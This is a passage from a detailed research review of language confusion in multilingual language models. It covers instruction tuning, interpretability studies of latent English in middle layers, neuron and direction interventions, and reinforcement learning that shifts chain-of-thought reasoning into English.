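|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51 | 12 | 91 | 50 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 15 | 86 | 53 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 11 | 90 | 56 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48 | 15 | 92 | 62 | 60 |

After English tuning, the models answered as many French or Hindi questions correctly as the copies tuned on those languages did, but they gave most of those answers in English. This confirms that wrong-language output can occur without a lack of knowledge, and that English-only tuning makes it much worse.

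About half of the base models' correct answers were already in English. Rahmati and colleagues interpret this as a bias from pretraining that English tuning then amplifies, and note that only 8% of Llama 3's pretraining data was multilingual. They also found that in three of the four models, English tuning changed parts of the later layers less than tuning on other languages did, which would be expected if the models were already close to answering in English.

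This fits the view that tuning selects something that was already there. It seems to conflict with the pass rates above 94% for the Llama base models because the tests measured different things. In the benchmark, any text in the right language counted as a pass and very short answers were excluded, whereas the trivia questions required a correct answer of a few words. But the base models' ratios are based on little evidence, because these models got only 9–18% of the trivia questions right on average, in either language.

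The training settings may also have affected the results. The team chose a single learning rate by how well the models learned the English task, the kind of choice that led to English answers in mT5. But the rate was low, half the one at which Llama 2 13B kept the right language after instruction tuning, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The paper doesn't report which language a copy tuned on German used to answer French questions, a test that was very informative for mT5. The ratio it uses compares only the question's language with English, so it couldn't register answers in German.

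### American English as a default

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces a similar preference, for American over British English, through every stage of training, using 1,813 pairs of words that differ in spelling or vocabulary. American spelling isn't an error when nobody has asked for British. But the American and British versions of a sentence mean the same thing, so researchers can compare their probabilities directly, which is much harder for answers in two languages.

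American forms were more common in all six pretraining datasets that the study examined, making up 73–87% of occurrences for spelling and 61–75% for vocabulary. They were also more common in all 21 datasets for later training, where they made up 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences, ranging from 65% in Dolly to 90% in a set of machine-written instructions. The later training data therefore pushed in the same direction as the pretraining data, and some categories, such as chat and safety data, had an even higher share of American forms.

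To find out what the models had learned, Nayeem and Rafiei took sentences that differed only in one of these words and calculated the average cost per token:

cost(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

British words often split into more tokens than American ones, which could distort a comparison of their probabilities, so the main test used only sentence pairs in which both versions had the same number of tokens. In five model families, including Llama and Gemma, both the base model and the tuned one assigned a lower probability to the British version than to the American one. The gap was larger after tuning in all five.

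The preference existed before tuning and grew during it. This is the pattern Rahmati and colleagues found for English answers to trivia questions, with better evidence about the base models. The growth doesn't show that the American wording of the tuning data was the cause. Tuning on any data might sharpen preferences a model already has, and Nayeem and Rafiei say that isolating its contribution would take a controlled experiment.

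The preference also persists when the prompt explicitly asks for British English. The study's classifier labelled 79% of GPT-4o's answers to English-language factual questions as American, and still labelled 45% as American when the prompt specified British English. Some of those labels will be wrong, because the classifier also labelled about 10% of British news articles as American and the models' answers were only about 50 words long, but the request still had only a partial effect.

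A controlled experiment could tune separate copies of one English-heavy base model on the same answers in English, German and Korean, with a suitable learning rate for each, and then test every copy with questions in French. If tuning teaches a rule about language, the German-tuned copy's wrong-language answers should be in German and the Korean-tuned copy's in Korean. If tuning mainly brings out assistant behavior that already favors English, both copies should still produce English, even though they were tuned on no English answers.

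The closest evidence so far is the Llama 2 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on English answers did far more harm than fine-tuning on German ones, but the experiment covered only translation to and from English.

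## How does a leaning towards English become an English answer?

A leaning towards English can change an answer only by changing which token comes next, whichever stage of training produced the leaning. It could do this at any of the 100 positions in a 100-token answer. The next token is usually in the required language, so the few positions where it isn't are the best place to see how the leaning works.

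### The confusion point

Marchisio and colleagues define a confusion point as the position where the first token of an unwanted language appears. To find out what distinguishes these positions, they had Command R generate 100 tokens in response to each of 15 Chinese prompts. English appeared in five of the answers, but the 1,500 positions included nine confusion points, because an answer can return to Chinese and then switch again.

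The test used nucleus sampling, so Command R sometimes wrote a token other than its most probable one. This method forms a nucleus by adding tokens, from the most probable down, until their probabilities reach a set total, here 75%. It then picks one at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose the four most probable tokens have probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The top three form the nucleus, and if the 20% token is English, the answer switches language with a probability of 20/85, or 24%. If one Chinese token has a probability of 90%, it is the whole nucleus and the answer can't switch.

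In one of the real answers, the English word "called" was the third most likely token, with a 22% chance within the nucleus. The table compares the confusion points with all other positions. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens, and is zero when one token has all of it.

| | Confusion points | Other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9 | 1,491 |
| Average nucleus size (tokens) | 3.56 | 1.61 |
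| Average entropy | 1.228 | 0.356 |

Part of this difference is built in, because the model cannot switch languages when the only token in the nucleus is Chinese. Comparing whole answers is more informative. Away from the confusion points, the answers that contained English had an average entropy of 0.337, slightly below the 0.365 of the all-Chinese answers. Command R was therefore no less certain in general when an answer went wrong, and its uncertainty was limited to a few positions.

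### How small risks add up

If every token has the same independent probability *p* of starting a switch, the chance of at least one switch in *n* tokens is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being in the wrong language, the chance of at least one slip is 9.5% over 100 tokens and 63% over 1,000. Reducing the risk over 1,000 tokens to 9.5% would require a per-token rate of 0.01%.

Nine confusion points in 1,500 tokens is a rate of 0.6%. If the switches were independent, about 45% of 100-token answers would contain at least one. That would be roughly seven of the 15 answers, but only five had one. Nine switches placed at random across 15 answers would fall in five or fewer about 7% of the time. Switches may therefore cluster, although the sample is far too small to be sure. Some prompts may make English more likely than others do, or one English word may make another more likely.

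These 15 answers also seem to have been unusually bad. When Marchisio and colleagues ran the benchmark's full set of Chinese prompts with the same sampling settings, 90.3% of the responses that passed the line check contained no stray English words. An error rate of about 0.1% per token would explain that result.

### Why one wrong token leads to more

As in translation models, an English word in the output makes further English more likely, because the text so far then looks more like an English or mixed-language document.

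How long the English lasts depends on a different probability from the one that starts it. Suppose a Chinese answer switches to English with probability *a* at each token and, once in English, returns to Chinese with probability *b*. In a long answer, the share of English approaches:

a / (a + b)

If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 50%, English makes up 0.2% of the answer, in stretches that average two tokens. If *b* is only 1%, English makes up 9% of the answer, in stretches that average 100 tokens. The model is equally likely to leave Chinese in both cases, but when it is less likely to return, it produces whole paragraphs of English instead of stray words.

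The start of an answer is a weak point, because no earlier output holds the model to a language. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who propose a steering method called Neural FOXP2, measured the leaning of Llama 3 8B over the first three tokens:

leaning = total probability of tokens in the language − total probability of English tokens

The result was negative for Hindi, Spanish, French and German, so English tokens were more likely in all four. But the prompts gave only weak cues about the output language, so English wasn't necessarily a mistake.

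In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested how much an answer's language depends on a single token. They gave Llama 3 8B the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark and found the confusion point in each answer that used the wrong language. They replaced the token at that point with the one produced by a copy of the model that other developers had tuned on multilingual conversations. The table shows line-level pass rates in percent.

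| | Original | One token replaced | Multilingual copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 languages | 36.5 | 68.9 | 96.8 |
| Italian | 34.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Russian | 28.0 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| Korean | 23.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 37.0 | 97.0 |

The replacement closed a little over half of the gap between the original model and its multilingual copy. Llama 3 could therefore often continue in the right language once it had the right token. Almost a third of the answers still failed, presumably because the leaning towards English could still take effect later in the answer.

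The experiment has no control that replaces a token at another position. The new token may also have changed more than the language, for example by giving the answer a better opening.

### How close the right language comes

When a model picks a token in the wrong language, one in the right language is usually among the leading candidates. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the points where Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made this error on a dataset chosen to provoke it. A token in the right language was among the three most probable at 99.29% of these points, but the wrong-language token was the most probable at 56.74% of them.

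The word "called" appeared in Command R's answer through random sampling, even though two other tokens were more likely. In most of Qwen3-8B's errors, however, the most probable token was in the wrong language, so always choosing it would not have prevented them.

The 99.29% may be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues' system sorts tokens into only four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. If they used the same groups for this figure, an Arabic token in a Hebrew sentence would count as suitable.

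They also found a simple arithmetic reason why some languages have an advantage. At its last step, the model compares an internal vector *h* with a fixed vector *e* for each token in the vocabulary. The token's score, or logit, is:

logit = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos(h, e)

The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors, and ‖e‖ is the length of the token's vector. A longer vector raises a positive score whatever the context. Suppose ‖h‖ is 50, a Hebrew token has length 1.0 and cosine 0.20, and an English token has length 1.1 and cosine 0.19. The Hebrew token fits the context better, but it scores 10.0 and the English token scores 10.45, which makes the English token about 1.6 times as likely.

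If vector length were unrelated to language, about 5% of each group's tokens would have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 10.7% for Chinese and Japanese, 4.6% for Latin script and 0.1% for the remaining scripts. In one example, dividing each token's score by its vector's length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. Zhang and colleagues point out that length can't be the only cause, because it doesn't explain confusion between English and Chinese, which both have many long vectors.

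The probabilities of a language's tokens also seem to rise and fall together. When *TLPO* trained models to make a few wrong-language tokens less likely at confusion points, wrong-language tokens that the training hadn't targeted became less likely too. The paper tentatively attributes this to internal components that serve a whole language.

### English in the middle layers

A model computes each token in a series of layers. It starts with a vector for the current token, and each layer adds an update to that vector, using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix *U*, which contains a fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

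The vector has the same size in every layer, so researchers can apply this last step early to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens. If *h*ⱼ is the vector after layer *j*, rescaled in the usual way, the lens gives:

pⱼ = softmax(U hⱼ)

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, decoded the intermediate layers of Llama 2, whose pretraining text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt contained four French words with Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" for the model to translate. The final layer gave the Chinese character for flower, but several earlier layers gave the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

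They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could read off both probabilities directly. The 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, went through three phases when translating into Chinese:

| Layers | Entropy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 of a possible 15 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

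Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They reject the simpler explanation that it translates into English, solves the task and translates back. They measured how closely the vector lined up with the directions that affect token scores. On their scale, the alignment was only about 20% until layer 70, when it rose to about 30%. The lens therefore misses much of what the vector holds in the middle layers.

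English in the middle layers is evidently not enough to produce an English answer. Whatever went wrong in the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the base version rarely answered in a different language from the prompt, even though its middle layers leaned towards English.

### Disputes over latent English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English plays a larger role than Wendler and colleagues allow. They had four models write free text instead of single words. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French ones, but it showed no English versions of grammatical words such as "du" and "le". In Mandarin, where spelling can't be confused with English, 71% of the words Gemma 2 wrote had shown up in English first. The figure for Aya 23, a model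 trained on 23 languages, was 41%.

Schut and colleagues pushed sentences towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector computed from sentences about that topic to the models' internal vectors. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that the source language wouldn't matter if the models represented concepts independently of language. But English vectors might also work better because a model trained mostly on English represents English sentences more precisely.

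Another of their experiments relates more directly to wrong-language output. They took the internal vectors for the same question about a capital city in two languages and blended them:

blend = α × h(German question) + (1 − α) × h(English question)

Llama 3.1 70B still usually got the capital right, so it seems to represent the fact in a form that the two languages share. But when the evidence about language was mixed, it tended to answer in English.

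Other work supports the view that models share concepts across languages. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) bases this argument on activation patching, which inserts internal vectors from one run of a model into another to find out what information they carry. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They then trained a second network to break the models' internal computations into simpler components, called features, and measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages.

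In all the 12-layer models, the middle layers used mostly features shared across languages, and the early and late layers used more language-specific ones. A model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese had the same structure, so shared middle layers don't depend on English. Harrasse and colleagues could replace one output language with another by changing a small set of features in the final layers. Even so, an English-heavy model might place its shared concepts closer to English.

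*LinguaMap* (2026) summarises the earlier studies as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon. The most recent comparison is more cautious. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same internal vectors, using up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The logit lens found the most English.
- The tuned lens, which adds a correction to each layer so that its reading better matches the model's final prediction, favoured the languages of the task.
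- A method that compares each vector with clusters of vectors from known languages also found less English than the logit lens.

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to anticipate the final language, which biases its results. The clustering method doesn't have this bias, but its results also differed from those of the logit lens. The methods seem to measure different things, because a vector can be close to German sentences overall and still give an English word a high score. High scores for English words matter more for wrong-language output, because the scores determine what the model writes.

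### The switch in the last layers

Nie and colleagues used the tuned lens to compare answers that stayed in the right language with answers that switched to the wrong one. They examined the top ten tokens in each layer of Llama 3 8B for prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English dominated the early and middle layers in both groups. Tokens of the required language overtook English in the last few layers when the answer stayed in the right language, but not just before a confusion point, where the answer switched.

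Some difference between the two groups was inevitable at the last layer, where the lens reads the prediction itself, which usually favours English just before an English token. Their similarity until so late is more informative. The English in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The tuned lens should have favoured the final language, so the English found in successful answers is more convincing, but a lens trained mostly on English text could also have introduced some of it.

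Next they looked for the neurons responsible. Every layer of Llama 3 8B includes 14,336 units that each add a fixed vector to the running total, multiplied by how active the unit is. To score a neuron, they used the probability of the English token *w* at the confusion point, calculated with and without the neuron's contribution *v*:

score = log p(w | h + v) − log p(w | h)

If a neuron raises the probability of the English token from 10% to 15%, its score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The highest scores were concentrated in the final layers. The scoring method probably exaggerates this concentration, because it measures a neuron's direct effect on the token but not its effect through later layers.

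The main test switched off 100 neurons for each language, selected in three ways, by setting their activity to zero while the model wrote its answers. The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language, and the average covers 14 languages other than English.

| Neurons switched off | Average | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Most often among the 300 highest scores | 35.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
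| Highest total score | 67.1 | 80.6 | 33.3 |
| Largest drop in score after multilingual tuning | 77.8 | 89.4 | 40.3 |

The effect is striking because a hundred neurons are only about 0.02% of the model's total. Switching off the neurons that most often ranked highly did not help, however, so the choice of neurons matters. The best method compared the neurons' scores with those in the multilingual copy, so it depended on knowing what a successful repair had changed.

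The side effects were small on average. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, although it fell by nine points in Vietnamese. Neurons selected on one set of prompts also worked on another, where accuracy rose from 39.9% to 74.3%. The multilingual copy had about 98% of its lines in the right language, so the averages don't support Nie and colleagues' description of the edited model as on par with it for most languages.

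### Removing the language signal

Deleting a single direction from a model's internal vectors can also turn Chinese answers into mostly English ones. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested this on Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the following procedure:

1. Run 20,000 sentences in English and their translations in Chinese through the model, and record the vectors in each layer.
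2. Find the main directions in which the vectors vary, using principal component analysis.
3. Choose the direction *d* that best separates the two languages.
4. While the model answers new prompts, remove that direction from its vectors in one layer.

If *μ* is the average vector across both languages, the removal is:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

This sets the vector's position along the language direction to the average for the English and Chinese sentences and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The model therefore gets a signal halfway between the two languages rather than no signal.

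With Chinese prompts, Chinese characters normally made up 89.0% of Qwen's output. Removing the direction in the early or middle layers made no difference, but removing it in the last layer cut the share to 17.6%, and the output shifted mainly to English. In Llama, the share fell from 93.4% to 26%. So the halfway signal favoured English in both models, as the blended vectors did in Llama 3.1 70B.

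Srivastav also pushed vectors along the language direction instead of removing it. A strong push at layer 18 of Qwen's 24 made answers to English prompts 99.4% Chinese, compared with 2.7% for equally large pushes in random directions. The switch therefore depends on the direction of the push, not just its size. Pushing from Chinese to English was easier than the reverse. The language could also change without the content changing. In one Llama example, a Spanish refusal became an English refusal.

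Some answers switch to English partway through. With the push applied to the middle of Qwen, one answer to a Spanish prompt started "La statement you provided" and continued in English. An answer to a Chinese prompt began in Chinese, gave Bob Dylan's name in Latin letters, and went on in English. Without the push, Qwen used the same name but returned to Chinese. A small leaning towards English may easily change the language of an answer at a foreign name, but this is only one example.

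The results for the last layer are less certain than those for layer 18. Both models had fewer than three billion parameters, and pushes in the last layer often made them repeat themselves. The score counts Chinese characters, so repetitive or garbled text in Latin letters would lower it as much as good English would. Random directions were used to test pushes but not removals, so they don't rule this out. Removing one direction also didn't fully eliminate the language, especially in Spanish, which suggests that the models store it in more than one place.

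### A suppressed ability with an uncertain origin

Switching off neurons can't teach a model Chinese, so if Llama 3 8B writes far more Chinese with 100 neurons switched off, it must already have been able to write it, and something was favouring English. The token replacements and the high ranks of right-language tokens also fit this explanation. The evidence is weaker for Korean, where most lines were still in the wrong language after the neurons were switched off. The multilingual copy passed every Korean prompt, but its extra training could have improved its Korean as well as removing the leaning towards English.

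The middle layers' leaning towards English probably comes from pretraining. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) gave Chinese questions to Llama 2 and to BLOOM, which had a more multilingual pretraining set. English dominated Llama 2's middle-to-upper layers, while BLOOM's contained a wider mix of languages. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar trend in translation between non-English languages, where English competed more strongly in Llama 2 than in the more multilingual Aya 23 and Apertus. The pattern is consistent across these models, although they also differ in other ways.

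The failure in the last layers could have a cause other than pretraining. Srivastav attributes the fallback to English-heavy pretraining, but only as a hypothesis, and both models tested had already been trained as assistants. Nie and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models, comparing two copies of Llama 3. Their results show that multilingual tuning weakens the neurons that favour English, but not whether those neurons already favoured English before any instruction tuning. Scoring the same neurons in the base model would help settle this.

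## Why does reinforcement learning move a model's reasoning into another language?

Reinforcement learning can move a model's reasoning into English even when the training problems are all in another language and come with no English answers. Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. In maths training, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it doesn't keep the working in one language. Researchers can track language and accuracy together during training, which makes the cause easier to identify than in a finished chat model.

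### Cross-lingual collapse

The clearest experiments are in *Cross-lingual Collapse*. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, into Ukrainian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained small chat models on one language at a time with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If some of the answers are in English and those are correct more often, the updates favour English, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

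After this training on Ukrainian problems, 0.3% of the words that Llama 3.2 3B wrote were Ukrainian and 96.8% were English. The paper's tables give two figures for the drop in the Ukrainian share, 82.6 and 97.6 points, so it started at either 83% or 98%. Accuracy on the Ukrainian problems rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. Both changes happened mostly between training steps 100 and 250. In one example, the model reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the wrong answer, then solved the problem in English at step 200.

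The table shows results on the translated GSM8K test, in percent. The starting values are the final ones minus the reported changes.

| Model and training language | Starting accuracy on English problems | Accuracy in the training language | Words in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 80.2 | 53.8 → 70.9 | 83 or 98 → 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, Korean | 70.8 | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 |
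| OLMo 2 1B, Chinese | 70.8 | 25.5 → 59.8 | 75.8 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Korean | 80.1 | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Chinese | 80.1 | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 73.8 | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Korean | 73.9 | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Chinese | 73.9 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 |

The model kept its language in five of these eight cases. So did HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver built with Korean in mind, and which kept 98.2% of its words in Korean. Size doesn't explain the difference. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, ended up using almost no Chinese or Korean, while Llama 3.1 8B kept more than 90% of its words in each language and still became about eight points more accurate.

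The paper argues that the collapse is worse in languages with less pretraining text. This fits Llama, which lost Ukrainian, some Korean and almost no Chinese. But it doesn't hold across models, since Qwen kept Ukrainian and OLMo lost Chinese.

The large OLMo model's gains came mostly from using English. Before training, it solved 35.8% of the problems when asked in English but not when asked in Chinese. After training, that fell to 9.9%, and the model solved 95.7% of the problems it could solve in Chinese when asked in English too. The reward seems to have taught it to apply the maths it could already do in English to Chinese questions, and there is little evidence that it became better at reasoning in Chinese.

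An earlier tendency that survived training can't fully explain these results. The models worked mainly in the required language before reinforcement learning, and the ones that lost it did so on exactly the kind of problem they were practising. The earlier training still matters because it made them better at maths in English, so reasoning in English earned more reward.

### Harder problems

Harder problems also seem to speed up the drift. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained only on the Korean version of GSM8K, 94.0% of its words on the test were still Korean. Adding harder problems from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection lowered the share to 14.5%. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, the share fell to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

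This comparison exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because the copy given harder problems trained for 2,000 steps and the other for only 1,000. After 1,000 steps on the harder mixture, 89% of the words on GSM8K and 69% on MATH500 were still Korean. Harder problems therefore made some difference over the same number of steps, but most of the collapse came in the second 1,000 steps, and the copy given easy problems didn't train that long.

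Another comparison better isolates the effect of the reward. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on the same mixture of problems, with worked solutions in Korean. It wrote 96.8% of its words in Korean on GSM8K and 94.5% on MATH500, so the harder problems alone don't make the model stop writing in Korean. It was also less accurate than the reward-trained copy, scoring 42.5% against 47.5% on GSM8K and 30.9% against 46.7% on MATH500.

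### Why a reward for correct answers can favour English

A short calculation shows why a gap in accuracy matters more on hard problems. It is an illustration, and real training departs from it in several ways. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average r(y) − b × D(new ‖ old)

Here r(y) is the reward for an answer *y*, b is the weight of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities of the new and old models. The best solution for a given problem has a standard form:

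new P(y) = old P(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To get the new probability of answering in English, add up this expression over all English answers. The result is the old probability of English, times the average of exp(r/b) over the old model's English answers, divided by Z. The same sum works for Ukrainian, and dividing one by the other removes Z:

new odds of English = old odds × (average exp(r/b) in English ÷ average exp(r/b) in Ukrainian)

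If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model's accuracy in a language is *a*, the average is a × exp(1/b) + (1 − a). When b is small, the first term is far larger than the second, so the formula becomes:

new odds of English ≈ old odds × (accuracy in English ÷ accuracy in Ukrainian)

This is the same as keeping only the old model's correct answers. Suppose the old model answers in English 10% of the time and in Ukrainian otherwise. On an easy problem, where its accuracy is 90% in English and 80% in Ukrainian, the share of English rises only to about 11%. On a hard problem, where its accuracy is 50% in English and 2% in Ukrainian, the share rises to about 74%.

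The formula combines the two explanations, since the old odds are the model's prior and the ratio of accuracies is the effect of the reward. If the model is equally accurate in both languages, the odds don't change. If the old model never writes English, no reward can make English more likely.

However, the formula badly underestimates Llama's collapse into English. Before training, Llama solved 80.2% of the problems in English and 53.8% in Ukrainian, a ratio of about 1.5. If every word that wasn't Ukrainian was English, the formula predicts that the share of English would rise from 2% to 3%, or from 17% to 23%, depending on which starting figure is right. The trained model actually wrote almost entirely in English.

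One likely reason is that the formula treats each problem separately, while real training changes weights that all problems share. A shift to English on one problem can therefore make English more likely on the next. If accuracy is 90% in English and 80% in the other language, training on one problem multiplies the odds of English by 1.125. If the whole shift carried over each time, 20 such problems would multiply the odds by about 10.5 and raise the probability of English from 10% to 54%.

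Accuracy in each language also changes during training, whereas the formula holds it fixed. And GRPO can reinforce only the answers the model writes, so a language that appears in one answer in a thousand will rarely be reinforced. This may be why Qwen kept writing in Ukrainian. It was more than twice as accurate in English as in Ukrainian, a larger ratio than Llama's, but it wrote almost no English on Ukrainian problems at the start of training. OLMo started at 94% Korean and still lost it, but it was more than ten times as accurate in English.

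### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ

When larger models have this problem, they usually mix languages rather than switch completely. One example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised examples first. *Cross-lingual Collapse* points out that DeepSeek didn't measure how much the languages mixed or in which direction.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) investigates which training stage causes the mixing. The researchers gave Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems to models at different stages, including Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ and the Qwen models it was built on. The table shows the percentage of problems on which a model switched between Chinese and English at least once, and the percentage of tokens that weren't in Chinese. Neither figure counts mathematical notation.

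| Model | Most recent kind of training | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised and preference tuning | 8.8 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised and preference tuning | 8.4 | 0.08 |
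| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus a language reward | 27.1 | 0.38 |

In the Qwen models, instruction tuning reduced language switching and reward training brought it back. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on five times as many problems as the pretrained model, so reward training must have added to whatever tendency survived from pretraining. Li and colleagues also found that a smaller model, Tina, mixed languages more as reinforcement learning went on. Its mixed-language answers scored better than its single-language answers to the same problems. GRPO would reinforce mixing under those conditions, so this is direct evidence for reward-driven drift.

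The DeepSeek results are harder to interpret. R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero, although DeepSeek had trained R1 with a reward to prevent mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that their test may have hidden some of R1-Zero's mixing because they always selected the most probable token. R1-Zero also wrote about twice as large a share of its tokens in the other language (last column), so it switched less often but stayed in that language longer.

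Even QwQ-32B-Preview wrote more than 95% of its tokens in Chinese, so this mixing is much milder than the collapse in Llama. It also went mostly one way, since with English prompts none of the models in the table switched languages on more than 0.6% of problems.

Models mix languages more often when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, using logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Reasoning on Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese prompts often included English or Chinese, and most models mixed more as the number of islanders rose from two to eight. Final answers were in the prompt's language more often than the reasoning was, perhaps because training focused more on the answers.

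The same study shows that mixing can spread without any reward. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning existing ones on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. The average entropy of the languages in the reasoning was 0.23 in the distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.07 in the original. A model that mixes languages may therefore have learned to do so by imitation.

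### Does mixing languages help?

Some researchers regard mixing languages as a useful strategy. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking all English text tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017).

Switching from Chinese to English may help the model in several ways. The English word "undefined" may be clearer in mathematics than its usual Chinese equivalents, and it takes one token instead of two. The model may also know some technical terms better in English. It sometimes switched languages completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

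The 5.6-point drop doesn't prove that reasoning in two languages works better than reasoning in one. QwQ also used English for routine phrases such as "wait" and "Final Answer", and blocking them may have disrupted its working for reasons unrelated to the mathematics.

On fill-in problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, the model was more accurate when the same restriction kept it in Chinese, but it still switched to English when allowed. This suggests that switching becomes a general habit, which the model follows even where it lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm. Using the classifier to guide switching raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

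Changing language helps more when the model is weak in the language of the prompt. Wang, Lange and colleagues restricted the reasoning of three distilled R1 models to one script at a time. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did better when they reasoned in Latin or Chinese characters than in the native script. Switching to Latin script raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by 44–115% in relative terms. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing one of them, so the benefit seems to come from using a stronger language rather than from mixing languages.

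English isn't always the stronger language. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve grade-school maths problems in English and in other languages. Depending on the language, about 3–9% of the problems had a correct solution in the other language but not in English. The model would probably have solved some of these in English on a second attempt.

Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to choose a language for each question. This raised its average score only from 76.6% to 77.7% on these problems, but from 73.7% to 78.1% on questions about food customs around the world. Choosing a language seems to matter more for cultural knowledge than for arithmetic.

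### Rewards for staying in the required language

DeepSeek based R1's language reward on the share of words in its reasoning that were in the required language, which slightly lowered its accuracy. *Cross-lingual Collapse* measures the cost of such a reward for Llama 3.2 3B in Ukrainian, using this formula:

total reward = reward for a correct answer + 0.5 × share of words in Ukrainian

A correct answer earns 1.0 if it is wholly in English and 1.5 if it is in Ukrainian. A wrong answer wholly in Ukrainian earns 0.5. The researchers also tried a fixed bonus of 0.5 for answers at least half in Ukrainian. In a third method, they left the reward unchanged but discarded every attempt that was at least half in English and had the model try again.

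| Training | Accuracy (%) | Words in Ukrainian (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Bonus in proportion to the Ukrainian share | 62.5 | 81.6 |
| Fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian answers | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Mostly English attempts discarded | 63.8 | 88.0 |

All three methods kept most of the reasoning in Ukrainian but lost about half of the gain in accuracy over Llama's starting score of 53.8%. The third is the most informative about the cause, because the collapse didn't happen once training could no longer reinforce attempts written mostly in English, even though a correct answer still earned the same reward.

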